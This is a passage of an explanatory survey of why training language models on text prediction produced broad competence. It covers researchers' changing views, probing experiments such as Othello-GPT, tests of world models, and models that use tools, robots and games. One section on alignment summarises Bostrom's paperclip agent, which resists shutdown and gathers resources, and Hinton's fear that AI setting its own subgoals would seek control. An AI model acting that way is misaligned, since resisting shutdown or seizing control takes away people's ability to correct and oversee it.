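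Hinton gave several reasons for changing his mind. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while he put the largest language models at a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain. Many copies of a digital model can also run with identical weights and share what each one learns by passing on changes to those weights, whereas a physicist has to spend years teaching a student quantum mechanics.

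Comparing GPT-4's knowledge and number of connections with a person's is a weaker test of their learning algorithms than it sounds. GPT-4 holds more knowledge partly because it was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and people also use their connections to see, walk and recognise faces. A fair comparison would give both the same experience.

Hinton made a more relevant point in autumn 2023, in a discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (transcribed in *CBMM10 Panel*). Researchers used to say that the brain needed far less data than a neural network. He thought they had been comparing an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a great deal, with a network that starts from nothing. The difference is much smaller if the network is a large language model learning a new task from a few examples. The same objection applies to comparing a professional games tester with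 an agent that had to learn Frostbite from scratch.

Some of the evidence that persuaded Hinton was more personal. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) describes how Hinton once replied to an interview request with "Fox News is an oxy moron." He asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It first replied that he was calling Fox News fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it explained that he was also comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug. Hinton was astonished. He came to argue, as Sutskever had, that predicting the next word really well requires understanding.

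At the MIT panel he said that for 50 years he had thought making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, and that he no longer thought so. This was a change of mind about method, but not quite the one at issue here, because a person can think AI should resemble the brain without thinking that it needs rewards or a body.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, addressed this much more directly on the same panel. He said that five years earlier the panelists would have been discussing how a system could learn abstract concepts, and perhaps how to ground it in the real world through a body or a simulation. "And it just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said. DeepMind had spent a decade building agents in simulated worlds, so his remark is some of the clearest testimony that the method itself was unexpected.

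He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. Without them, people would have had to go straight to nuclear or solar power. Similarly, AI researchers could draw on an enormous record that people had already made, which held more information than any of the researchers had realised. On this view, DeepMind's researchers may have been right about how hard it is to build intelligence from scratch, but they underestimated how much of the work people had already done by writing things down.

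Hassabis did not abandon grounding altogether. He thought some of it "seeps" into a model through human feedback, because the people who judge the answers live in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière develop this idea further. He also thought that the models of 2023 were poor at planning, often got facts wrong and needed better memory.

Sutton made a narrower admission in his 2025 interview with Patel. He called the success of neural networks at language surprising and said that people had not expected it, because language had seemed different from other problems. But he still defined intelligence by goals, so he did not conclude that these networks were intelligent.

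### Those who expected it and those who were not persuaded

Sutskever and Branwen had expected text prediction to take models far toward general competence, because a model can keep improving at it only by learning more about what produced the text. Both correctly predicted the direction of progress years before most of their colleagues.

Even so, neither had forecast that prediction alone would be enough. Sutskever co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, with its warning about limits, as did Dario Amodei, who later headed Anthropic and also co-wrote OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. All three expected large gains from further scaling but could not say in advance which abilities it would bring.

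LeCun had less reason to change his mind than his critics sometimes suggest. GPT-4 disproved his claim that a model trained on text would not learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it, but his theory had always given prediction a much larger role than RL. GPT-4's exam results were evidence against his view that a system would have to predict video and the physical world, at least for knowledge that people can express in words. They were hardly evidence against his view that planning would need further components.

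Marcus didn't change his mind either. He later said his main claim in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not stop language models from making things up and reasoning badly. GPT-4 still did both, so he could fairly say that it had not refuted him. But his earlier criticism had relied on particular mistakes, most of which larger models of the same kind stopped making. The later claim is easier to defend because it concerns how reliable a model is rather than which questions it can't answer at all. It is also harder to test, since a model can become much more reliable and still make some mistakes.

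The computer-vision researcher Pietro Perona gave the clearest case for embodiment on the MIT panel, a few minutes before Hassabis spoke. He accepted that prediction is enough for a system that never acts, and that correlations are very good for predicting. A system meant to change the world has to learn what causes what, and he thought it could do this only by carrying out experiments. His students had built software that could recognise about 100,000 species, more than any naturalist can. But he said no machine of the time came close to even "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the result.

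Perona's argument is sound for facts nobody has discovered yet, but less convincing for other causal knowledge, because scientists publish their experiments and a model can learn from the reports. If a paper describes how seedlings grew taller when a botanist doubled their light and changed nothing else, a reader can learn that light was the cause without growing any seedlings. So the argument mostly supports claim (c), about acting and learning from the results, and does little to explain how a text-trained model could do so well on biology exams.

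### How alignment researchers pictured general AI

The training method mattered particularly to researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Many of them had pictured the first general AI as an agent that maximises a reward or some other fixed goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would try to gain resources and prevent people from switching it off, because these steps are useful for almost any goal. This picture seemed to fit the most impressive AI systems of the 2010s, which were reinforcement learning agents that learned to get the highest possible score.

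In September 2022, the essay *Simulators*, by a writer using the name janus, argued that this picture did not fit models like GPT-3. Training had made such a model good at continuing text, whoever the text was about. Given the start of a negotiation between a landlord who wants a higher rent and a tenant who wants a lower one, the model can write both parts and has no reason to favour either. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters, which janus called simulacra, to things that happen under those laws. The goals belong to the characters.

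This changed the safety problem but did not remove it. A character that plans a fraud can cause real harm if a user follows its plan or connects the model to email, and janus accepted that simulated characters could act as agents. RLHF also trains a model to produce text that earns a high score, so the account fits a base model better than it fits the finished GPT-4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to develop the older picture, objected in April 2023 to the idea that a model trained on human text would merely imitate people. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. For example, a person can easily choose pairs of primes, multiply them, and fill a web page with each product followed by its factors. To predict the factors, a model would have to factor the product, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Training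 therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text. The example shows that the prediction task doesn't limit a model to human ability, but not that a real model will exceed it, since no amount of training on such a page would teach GPT-4 to factor very large numbers.

By 2023, Hinton's worry combined the two pictures. He thought that AI systems lack the built-in motives people have, such as finding food and staying alive. According to Sara Brown, he feared that someone would give AI systems "the ability to create their own subgoals", and that they would then discover that gaining control helps with nearly everything else. This is Bostrom's argument about resources and off switches, applied to an ability that people might add to a text predictor after it has learned about the world.

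## 2021–2026: explanations of why predicting text taught so much

Hassabis's comparison of the internet to coal and oil suggests that GPT-4 was competent because people had already learned a great deal by acting in the world, and it could learn this from what they wrote. Researchers have offered three other explanations. Prediction may force a model to represent the causes behind a text, the variety of text may rule out narrow shortcuts, and predicting what people write may take more ability than writing it. All four explanations could be true, but they rest on different evidence and have different implications for what else models could learn from prediction.

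### Text as inherited experience

Much of the text on the web records what people did and what happened next. A chemist reports that a mixture turned blue, a programmer posts an error message and then the change that fixed it, and someone corrects a student's proof. A model that learns to predict these documents learns which results tend to follow which actions, without mixing chemicals or running code itself. OpenAI's browser agents had to discover how a website works by clicking at random, even though many web pages explain how to book a flight.

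Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, tested whether such second-hand experience helps an agent. They used six simple RL environments, including CartPole, where a program moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on it. For the first ten episodes, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose the actions from a written description of the situation. A small RL program learned from the record of those episodes, then continued by trial and error. It collected up to four times as much reward as a program that started from scratch, even though the language model's own play was often far from optimal. Starting from a record of random actions helped much less. CartPole is a standard exercise that many people have explained online, so the experiment is weaker evidence about environments nobody has described.

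*Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), by Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who works on robot learning, discusses why models that predict video have not achieved what models that predict text have. Video contains far more detail about how objects fall, break and collide, so it should teach models more than text does if the results of action are all that matters. Levine suggests that language models may copy the results of human thought, through "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", rather than learn in the way the mind does. The view that the mind learns by something like next-token prediction appeals to scientists because they prefer simple theories that explain a lot, and this simple method produces abilities like those of the mind.

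For example, a video of a boiling kettle shows the lid rattling. A sentence about the kettle may state somebody's conclusion that steam is pushing the lid up, which a video model would have to infer from the pixels. According to Levine, a language model learns people's concepts as well as their observations, and it can do this without being able to form such concepts from raw experience.

Video may have lagged behind for other reasons. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have made much less use of video than of text, and have mostly used video generation for entertainment. Much of the detail in a video, such as the movement of leaves, is also hard to predict and useless for reasoning, whereas a writer has already chosen what is worth mentioning. Researchers at Meta and New York University see that selection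 less favourably. According to The Decoder, their paper *Beyond Language Modeling* calls text a lossy compression of reality. Like Levine, they refer to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave.

Comparisons with the brain don't settle whether models copy human concepts or work out similar ones for themselves, because either kind of model could match brain activity. Researchers at Freie Universität Berlin compared brain scans of eight people looking at pictures of everyday scenes with the numbers a language model produces for a written description of each scene, and found striking similarities. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 424*, treats the study as more evidence that AI systems and brains converge on similar ways of representing the world.

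### Probing and Othello-GPT

The records people left in text can't fully explain GPT-4's competence, because it could also handle problems that probably nobody had written about, such as stacking a laptop on nine eggs. Sutskever's argument about the detective novel offers an explanation. He argued that a model has to represent what a text is about to predict it well. Researchers call such a representation a world model if a system can use it to work out how things are or what will happen.

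The training method alone doesn't reveal what a network represents, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people also learn largely by predicting what they will sense next, yet someone who expects a tiger to pounce is thinking about the tiger rather than about predicting sensations.

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to work out some fact from these numbers. A linear probe can only add them up with different weights, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. If a probe does well on a trained network and badly on an untrained one, the network has learned something about that fact.

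The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A square's colour can therefore depend on many earlier moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and D6, with no information about the board or the rules.

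Othello-GPT's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games could not fully explain this, because the error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02% when Li's team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. A nonlinear probe of the network classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

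Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network did represent the board linearly. The earlier probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network encoded which discs belonged to the player about to move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the activations in the middle of a calculation. They chose an altered board B′, for example with one white disc turned black, and repeatedly adjusted the activations x:

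x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the board according to the probe, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers then compared the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per position, down from 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked just as well on boards that could never occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. So the network used its representation of the board to choose moves, even in positions that could not have appeared in its training data.

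Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The researchers recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. But Othello is a very small world with exact rules, while a document about real life rarely contains everything needed to work out the situation it describes.

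### Places, dates and colours

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models represent where real places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, the probes explained 91% of the variation in location. They also explained 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in the locations of places within New York City. The probes generally did better on larger models.

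A probe could predict locations well even if the model had no map. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe itself could learn that places in Kenya are near the equator and places in Norway are far north. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This share rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called these results weak evidence that the model itself had learned the geography. They also found individual neurons that tracked location or date, and altered them to check that they affected the model's output.

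In 2021 Mostafa Abdou's team found that BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words, arranged colours in a way related to a standard three-dimensional colour space. This supports Sutskever's remark that information about colours leaks into text. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that prompts could get language models to connect words for colours and directions to a simple world, such as positions on a grid. This helps answer the worry that swapping "left" and "right" in every text would leave the relations between words unchanged. A model can learn the relations from text and then learn which side is which from a few examples.

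### Accurate predictions from incoherent models

Good predictions can come from a poor representation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that always gives all seven columns equal probability has no representation of the board, but its next move would be legal in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

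Vafa's team trained models on routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, written as directions such as "east" and "north". They trained some models only on the shortest routes, some on nearly shortest routes and some on random ones. All the models gave valid directions for at least 96% of new trips, and the team could usually use probes to identify which intersection a model had reached.

The researchers then added two harder tests. The first checked whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. A model with a coherent map should, because a driver has the same choices after either route. The second gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one and measured the share of trips that were valid. The table gives each model's score on the first test, out of 1, and its share of valid trips on the second.

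| Training routes | Number of routes | Same-intersection test | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Nearly shortest | 31 million | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the third model's directions, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The model's occasional mistakes don't explain this, because adding random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate gave a much more accurate map. Yet the model handled almost every detour, and its performance dropped substantially only when three-quarters of its turns were replaced, so an incoherent map can evidently be good enough for a lot of driving.

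Physics provided another test. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should follow Newton's law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

If the network had predicted orbits by working out the forces, it should have learned to predict those forces easily, but its predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The software found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

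*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes part of this failure to the way Vafa's team had divided coordinates into separate tokens, which kept the network from learning how positions relate to each other. Even after the researchers fixed this, a network given a long stretch of each orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. It began to calculate gravitational forces only when they limited it to the two most recent positions. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is what Newton's laws require, but they provide little data for fitting an ellipse.

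So prediction rewards any pattern that works on the training data, even if it isn't the deepest cause, and an ellipse works very well for orbits. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. Models they trained to draw the whole board often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier probing results, because a network can contain information about the board without relying on all of it to learn a new task.

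Researchers have found incoherence in large language models too. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people are sitting. It got every answer right when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency, while the best model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, scored 0.53.

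More recent tests have also found weaknesses. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that leading models were unreliable at predicting what would change after an action in a text game, especially when the surroundings caused the change or predicting it required arithmetic. In a 2026 test called ENACT, they did little better than chance at predicting the results of several physical actions in a row, which people found easy. Sutton denies that language models have world models at all. The probing results make that hard to accept for Othello-GPT, but they don't show that a large model has one coherent representation of everything it can discuss.

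### The variety of text

The orbit network had only one kind of task. A person who writes about planets may also explain why a heavier star makes them move faster, work out the force on a satellite, or describe what would happen if the Sun disappeared. Knowing that an orbit is an ellipse doesn't help with most of these. According to this explanation, the more kinds of text a model has to predict, the fewer shortcuts work for all of them, and general-purpose representations become the easiest way to reduce the loss. Varied text also contains the many small learning problems that give rise to in-context learning.

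The taxi experiment offers some support. The model trained on random routes did far better at detours than the others, probably because it had seen many situations that never arise on an efficient trip. It also had the most data, but that alone can't explain its advantage. The model trained on nearly shortest routes was larger than the one trained on the shortest routes and had ten times as many examples, yet it did slightly worse.

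Othello results support the same conclusion. A network trained on random games made far fewer illegal moves than one trained on championship games, which chose an illegal move about 5% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-game network handled detours almost perfectly, while the championship network failed immediately. Skilled play covers only a small part of the game, but the random dataset was also more than a hundred times larger.

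These experiments varied the situations within one task, while web text also varies the tasks. DeepMind's XLand agents trained on a huge number of tasks, but their skills stayed within the one simulated world those tasks shared.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting sufficiently diverse data may teach a model a mixture of predictive models, covering actions, their effects and interactions. A mixture would fit the evidence better than a single model of the world, because it would explain why GPT-4 was good at so many things but still inconsistent about where three people sat in a row. The explanation is weak on what counts as "sufficiently" diverse, since nobody has a measure of variety that researchers could have used in 2019 to work out how much text a model needed.

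### Predicting people and surpassing them

A model trained on human writing can in principle become more capable than the people who wrote it, though many people have assumed it can't. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* says its writer was confused about this for a long time. Yudkowsky's example of multiplying primes shows why it is possible, and *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives other examples that are closer to ordinary text. Scientists who write up an experiment have already seen the outcome, but a model has to predict it. Predicting exactly which mistake somebody will make requires knowing them well, even though making the mistake takes no skill. People may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

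A model can also surpass the average writer in a simpler way. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question online get it right and the others all make different mistakes. A good predictor gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so a program that always picks the most likely answer is right every time. This method can't take a model beyond what the writers collectively know, and it gives the wrong answer when the most common answer is a misconception.

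Critics questioned how much Yudkowsky's argument reveals about real models. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one pointed out that people's brains also face a prediction task with no upper limit. Predicting every signal from the eye perfectly would require understanding nearly everything in view, but nobody concludes that people can do it. The important question is how a system uses its limited capacity. A model gains little by trying to predict somebody's random typing errors, and the easiest way to predict systematic ones may be to reason as that person does. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the essay only to refute the claim that imitation can't lead beyond human ability. The argument is sound in that narrower form, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 learned what it did.

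Another commenter raised LeCun's argument that a model's errors build up as it writes. If each token has a probability e of taking the text off course, and the model never recovers, the chance that n tokens stay on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, its chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000. One commenter gave the example of a chess analysis in which ChatGPT wrongly writes that the queen has been captured and then treats this as true. The calculation assumes the model never recovers from an error. Someone replied that people make similar slips all the time and fix them, though the first commenter had found that ChatGPT almost never admitted a move was illegal unless told so. The calculation is a good argument that early models would struggle to work alone for long, but it doesn't show a limit on how much they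 could learn from text that people wrote.

### Where the explanations disagree

If Levine is right, video models will continue to reason poorly even with much more data and computation, because video doesn't record people's reasoning as text does. If models instead learn the hidden causes of whatever data they are trained to predict, video models should eventually learn to reason too. Yang and colleagues are also optimistic about video. A video model that learned to reason without any text would be strong evidence against Levine.

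The variety explanation predicts that a very large model trained on a narrow collection, such as only chess games or only tax law, would stay narrow. It also predicts that adding many other physics problems to the orbit network's training would make Newton's law more useful than an ellipse, which would be easy to test. A model that only inherits experience should do worst on subjects people have written least about, whatever the size of its training set. Failures at predicting the results of physical actions fit this prediction, but they would also fit a model that had learned many partial representations.

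Most of the detailed evidence comes from models much smaller than GPT-4. Othello-GPT had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 moves, and even Gurnee and Tegmark's largest model was one its developer had released for study. Outside researchers can't probe a company's model without access to its activations, and few can afford to retrain a large model on different text. They have tested leading models mainly by asking them questions, as in the seating puzzles and ENACT. These tests reveal inconsistencies but not their causes.

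Yudkowsky's claim has also become harder to test. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do was already academic by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data, RLHF and other methods. When a newer model does something no person has done, it may have learned much of the necessary knowledge through prediction, but its success can't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

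## 2021–2025: tools, robots and game worlds added to language models

With Universe, OpenAI had planned for an agent to become generally capable by operating computers. Roboticists such as Brooks expected reasoning to come last, after perception and movement. Developers instead started with models that had already learned from text, then connected them to search engines, calculators, robots and games. Comparing the models with and without these additions shows fairly clearly what they had not learned from text.

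### Calculators and search engines

Karpas, Abend and colleagues at AI21 Labs, a company that builds language models, argued in *MRKL Systems* (May 2022) that such models would always need outside help. They gave two main reasons. A model's training data doesn't include today's exchange rate or the names in a company's client database. They also thought some reasoning, with arithmetic as the main example, was "beyond the reach of the neural approach". They proposed a system in which a small network sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or the language model itself.

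If a calculator does the sum, the network only has to work out which sum the question asks for. Karpas's team at AI21 trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this with one-digit numbers. With the calculator, it then got every addition problem right for numbers of up to nine digits. Without a calculator, GPT-3's accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, to 9% for five-digit sums. But when the team trained its model on numbers written as digits and tested it on numbers spelled out in words, the system got only 16% of the problems right.

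OpenAI had already given GPT-3 a web browser. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, then replied with one of ten kinds of command, such as searching, following a link or saving a quotation. Pretraining had not taught it the format of these commands, so OpenAI first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared pairs of its answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons.

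The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. So five years after Universe, a model could research a question in a browser about as well as people could, although it received text rather than the pixels given to Universe's agents. RL contributed little to this. Judges preferred a model trained with RL to the imitation model 58% of the time, but they preferred the imitation model's best answer out of 64 to its single answer 68% of the time. Combining the two methods brought no significant further benefit. Nakano and colleagues considered pretraining crucial because it had already taught GPT-3 to understand a page and compose an answer.

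At Meta, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to use tools without rewards or human demonstrations of whole tasks. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few examples of how to call each of five tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. In a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 people, or 29%, passed a test, it might ask the calculator for 400/1400 just before the percentage. A program ran each call and kept it only if

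L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss on the next few tokens when it has both the call and the result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. Here the calculator's answer, 0.29, makes "29%" much easier to predict, so the call stays. The researchers then trained GPT-J on the text with the useful calls included, so it learned when to use a tool entirely through next-token prediction.

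The next table gives some of the results, in percent. The arithmetic test consists of short word problems, and the date test consists of questions such as "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?"

| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J trained to use tools | GPT-3 without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dates | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

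GPT-3 was about 25 times as large as GPT-J. Its size helped more with general knowledge than a simple search tool did, but it didn't help with dates, because a model can't work out today's date from documents written earlier. The tools gave little benefit to models with fewer than about 775 million parameters.

By early 2023, chain-of-thought prompting had already made models much better at school maths problems, although arithmetic might still have seemed to be another weakness that only tools could fix. GPT-4 soon did well on SAT Math. Karpas and colleagues were right that models need outside sources for current and private information, but they greatly underestimated how well a neural network could learn to reason about mathematics. They also predicted that no language model would be as dependable at sums as a pocket calculator from the 1970s. This prediction is harder to fault, because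 a calculator is always right and costs almost nothing to run.

### Language models that plan for robots

A language model can list the steps for cleaning up a spill, but it doesn't know whether there is a sponge in the room or whether a robot can pick it up. SayCan, a Google system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), combined the model's knowledge with the robot's. The robot had a set of skills it had already learned, each with a short description in words. For each skill, the system calculated

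score = P(description | request and steps so far) × V(skill | what the robot senses)

P is the probability that the language model gives to the description as the next step. V indicates how likely the skill is to work in the robot's current situation. It comes from a value function, an estimate of future reward like the one DeepMind's Atari agent learned. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the value function might give them 0.02 and 0.9. Multiplying P by V gives scores of 0.01 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

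The language model chose among skills that the robot already had and did not control its movements directly. But the researchers found that the robot performed better when they simply gave it a better language model. Progress in predicting text therefore carried over to robots without the robots needing more practice.

SayCan's language model received no images of the room. Driess, Xia and colleagues added images in *PaLM-E* (2023), published in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4. They combined PaLM with a network that processes images and trained the two together to convert pictures and readings from the robot into the same kind of numbers that PaLM uses for words, so a prompt could contain a picture in the middle of a sentence. The training data included material from the web and records of robots at work, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey, reports that this mixture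 gave better results than training on single tasks.

Igor Mordatch helped create PaLM-E. In 2016, he and Gauthier had argued that an agent understands language only if it can use it to achieve its goals. PaLM-E used language this way, but it had learned the language first. It also still produced text, so separate networks that had learned short movements had to carry out its instructions.

### Robot hands in 2026

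The embodied view has held up best for physical skill, where investment is growing quickly. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that more than 200 companies working on robots and related technology attended Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, up from just over 80 a year earlier. The conference also listed dexterous hands as a major product category for the first time. In October, *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from 'The Addams Family'* (DeGeurin, 2026) described a detached robot hand that can type on a keyboard and play a video game.

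Robot hands of human size and shape are so fragile or expensive that they are good only for research and demonstrations, and will probably remain so for the immediate future, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Lee (2026), *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas robot, told the magazine that designers are "always giving up on something", often reliability or ease of manufacture.

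This fits Moravec's observation that movement is harder than reasoning for machines. It is weaker evidence that a system has to learn by acting, because part of the problem is mechanical, such as fragile fingers that even perfect control software would not fix.

### GPT-4 and RL agents in Crafter

Researchers can compare a language model with an RL agent more directly by putting both in the same game. Crafter is a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The player has 17 actions and tries to stay alive while unlocking 22 achievements, such as drinking water, making a stone pickaxe and finding a diamond. In *SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 first took notes on the paper that introduced the game. At every step, it then answered nine questions, such as which objects were nearby and which task was most urgent. Its answer to the ninth question determined its action.

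The table compares it with RL agents trained for a million steps. DreamerV3 was the best RL agent at the time, and PPO is the algorithm OpenAI had used for Dota 2.

| Player | Score | Reward | Steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not given |
| GPT-4 with notes | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

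The reward is roughly the number of achievements the player unlocks in a game. The score is

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i)] − 1

where s_i is the percentage of games in which the player unlocks achievement i. This formula favours breadth. If there were only two achievements, a player who unlocked each of them in half of all games would score 50%, while one who always unlocked the first and never the second would score 9%. GPT-4's lead was much larger in score than in reward because it more often unlocked achievements that agents rarely reach by chance. It was over ten times as likely as the RL agents to make a stone pickaxe or collect iron.

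GPT-4's success depended heavily on the notes. Without them, it earned a reward of 0.5, less than random play. GPT-4 also never placed a stone on the ground, an achievement that is easy to earn by accident, because the paper didn't mention any benefit in doing so. But it could learn a little from the game itself. When the researchers deleted the rule that a player must be near a table to make a wooden pickaxe, GPT-4 failed several times and then worked out the missing rule. The delay lowered its reward to 9.4.

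The comparison was unequal. The RL agents had no access to the paper. DreamerV3 and PPO also had to learn to interpret the screen, while a separate program identified the objects for GPT-4 and gave their distances. The limit of a million steps also favoured GPT-4. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes an RL agent that received suggestions from GPT-4 and had clearly overtaken SPRING after five million steps. The result also depended on the model. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING did much worse with GPT-4-turbo, a later and cheaper version.

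Crafter's rules also mostly agree with common sense, and GPT-4 scored 81% on a multiple-choice quiz about them in *Mars* (2024). *Mars* also built versions of the game with altered rules. In one type of altered game, a language-model agent did worse when it was given Crafter's usual rules, possibly because it relied on them instead of learning from what happened in the game. One would expect this weakness in a system whose knowledge comes from other people's experience.

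### Three routes to diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft itself is much harder. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground, which takes someone experienced about 20 minutes. Three systems did this in 2022 and 2023, each with a different method.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the training method of language models to video. Web videos of Minecraft don't record which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. It then trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That network labelled 70,000 hours of web video with actions. A second network, VPT, learned to predict a player's next action from what had happened so far, much as a language model predicts the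 next token.

After this training, VPT could chop down trees and build a crafting table. OpenAI trained it further on videos of the early game and then with RL, after which it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. RL from a random start earned almost no reward. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that chooses to attack half the time, at random, has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

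RL from scratch did succeed a few months later. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. As it plays, DreamerV3 trains a world model to predict the observations and reward that follow each action. It then improves its policy on sequences of up to 16 steps generated by the world model. So human data isn't essential for this task, but DreamerV3 still relied heavily on prediction. It had simpler controls than VPT, with a single command for crafting an item.

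The third system, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), played by writing programs. It used GPT-4 to choose a task that suited its surroundings, write code to do it and correct the code using messages from the game, such as a notice that it needed two more planks. Another copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. Voyager saved programs that worked and reused them later, so it could build on its experience even though GPT-4's weights never changed. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and a diamond tool in one. A version that couldn't save its programs never made a diamond tool.

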